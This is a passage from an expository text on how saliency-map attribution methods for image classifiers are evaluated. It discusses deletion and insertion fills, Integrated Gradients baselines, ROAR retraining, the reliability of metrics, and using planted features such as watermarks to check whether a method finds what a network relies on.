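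In a linear model, the best possible ranking orders pixels by their weight times the difference between the pixel and the fill. Integrated Gradients computes this product if its baseline is the same colour as the fill. With a black baseline it scores the two pixels 1.8 and 1.6, and with a grey one 0.3 and 0.6, which reverses their order. Each baseline therefore does better in the test that uses its own colour as the fill. A paper that uses black for both gives Integrated Gradients a built-in advantage.

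*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the result for black fill. For a linear model, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best ranking. The paper also claims that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel.

That second claim seems to have the order backwards. Such noise raises a pixel by 0.5 on average, so in the example it adds 1.5 to the output through $a$ but only 1 through $b$. Because a lower output gives a better deletion score, changing $b$ first scores best, which is the reverse of the gradient's ranking. The broader conclusion still holds, since the best order depends only on the weights with noise, but also on the pixel values with black fill.

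### Eleven fills on real networks

Picard and colleagues then tested how much the choice of fill matters for ResNet50 on ImageNet, using about 14,000 maps and 11 fills. Some fills were single values, such as zero or the average. Others added noise, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or kept only part of the image's frequency content. The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed substantially with the fill. A researcher could therefore pick a fill that favoured a particular method, perhaps without realising it.

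Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50, but this may not be a good reason to prefer insertion. The researchers measured how far each altered image lay from the network's training images by comparing the network's internal responses to both. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while deletion got most of its score from images closer to it. Insertion starts with nothing but fill, so it mostly rewards methods that quickly restore something recognisable. The rankings may agree across fills simply because every fill poses this same unusual task. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings became somewhat unstable too.

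A good fill for removed pixels would remove information without producing a strange image, but none of the standard fills did both. The fills that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. With most of the standard fills, the network made a confident prediction even when the image contained nothing but fill.

Picard and colleagues use the example of the husky and the snow to show why filling in the missing region with a generative model can fail. A faithful map ranks the snow highest, so the test replaces it first. Because the rest of the image shows a dog in a snowy landscape, the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The output hardly changes, and the faithful map gets a bad score. When the test later removes the dog, the model fills that region with snow too, which adds evidence for the class.

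One proposal is to replace removed pixels with a fill made for each network, an image optimised so that the layer before the output is as close to zero as possible. For the same amount of information removed, this fill made images less strange than the standard fills did. But the optimisation may not find the best image, and the fills differ so much between networks that their scores are hard to compare.

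Retraining is another way to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues, removes the top-ranked pixels from the whole dataset, trains a new network on what is left and measures the drop in accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, but it isn't the network that the maps explained. Zhou and colleagues point out that ROAR can therefore wrongly suggest that a feature didn't matter to the original network. If the original relied on only one feature and a second was just as informative, the new network could switch to the second and lose no accuracy.

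BackX largely avoids having to choose between testing the network on strange images and testing a different network. Experimenters can replace the pixels under the trigger with their true values from the clean photograph, so they don't need an arbitrary fill, but natural photographs have no such clean copy.

### Disagreement among metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined this kind of score in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They found that papers calculated the scores inconsistently and that the differences could significantly change the results. They also applied measures of reliability from psychological testing, and concluded that the scores for individual maps could be too unreliable to rank methods. An average over thousands of images may still be stable, but it is little help to someone choosing between two conflicting maps of one photograph.

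Combining scores hasn't stopped rankings from depending on the fill. The symmetric relevance gain subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce this dependence, and it worked for the fills its developers tried. But when Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, the rankings still changed with the fill. They suggest that the original test left out the fills that remove the most information.

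Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that a recent review counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. With so many, an author can probably find one on which a new method comes first, just as an author can find six photographs on which it looks best. Choosing the metric, the fill and the attribution baseline before seeing any results would guard against this, and reporting several fills would show readers whether the ranking depends on one of them.

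### From planted features to natural ones

The main objection to planted features is that a method that finds them may still fail to find natural ones. A watermark is small, has sharp edges and sits in one place, while a trained network may combine fur, ears, posture and snow in ways no experimenter designed.

The evidence partly supports this objection, because results don't carry over reliably even from one planted feature to another. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP's performance depended strongly on whether the alteration was a watermark or something less distinct. In BackX, a different group of methods performed best on small photographs than on traffic signs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say their synthetic results complement tests in real applications but don't replace them.

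Part of the reply is that failing such a test is more informative than passing it. When a network's accuracy comes entirely from a hue shift and a map points elsewhere, the method has failed on a problem much simpler than the ones people use it for. That doesn't prove the method will fail on every natural feature, but we can no longer presume that a convincing picture can be trusted. Some natural faults also closely resemble planted ones. The notch in the retinal photographs described earlier was a small mark in a fixed position, much like a watermark.

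A planted feature makes a better test when it is close to the case at hand. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, researchers train one that must use a known feature and check that the chosen attribution method highlights it. For the husky classifier, this could mean taking the same photographs, assigning the labels "wolf" and "husky" at random, and placing every "wolf" on snow and every "husky" on grass. A network of the same design that reached 95 per cent accuracy would have to be using the background. If the method still highlighted the animal, there would be little reason to trust it when it did the same for the real classifier.

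The copy in a dry run relies on the background alone, whereas the real classifier may combine the background with the animal. Keeping 80 per cent of the original labels would make the copy more realistic but the right answer less exact, as in the watermark example with $r = 0.8$.

A dry run also tests only for faults that somebody has thought of. To look for others, an auditor can only plant several kinds of feature, large and small, sharp and diffuse, and see which kinds the method misses.
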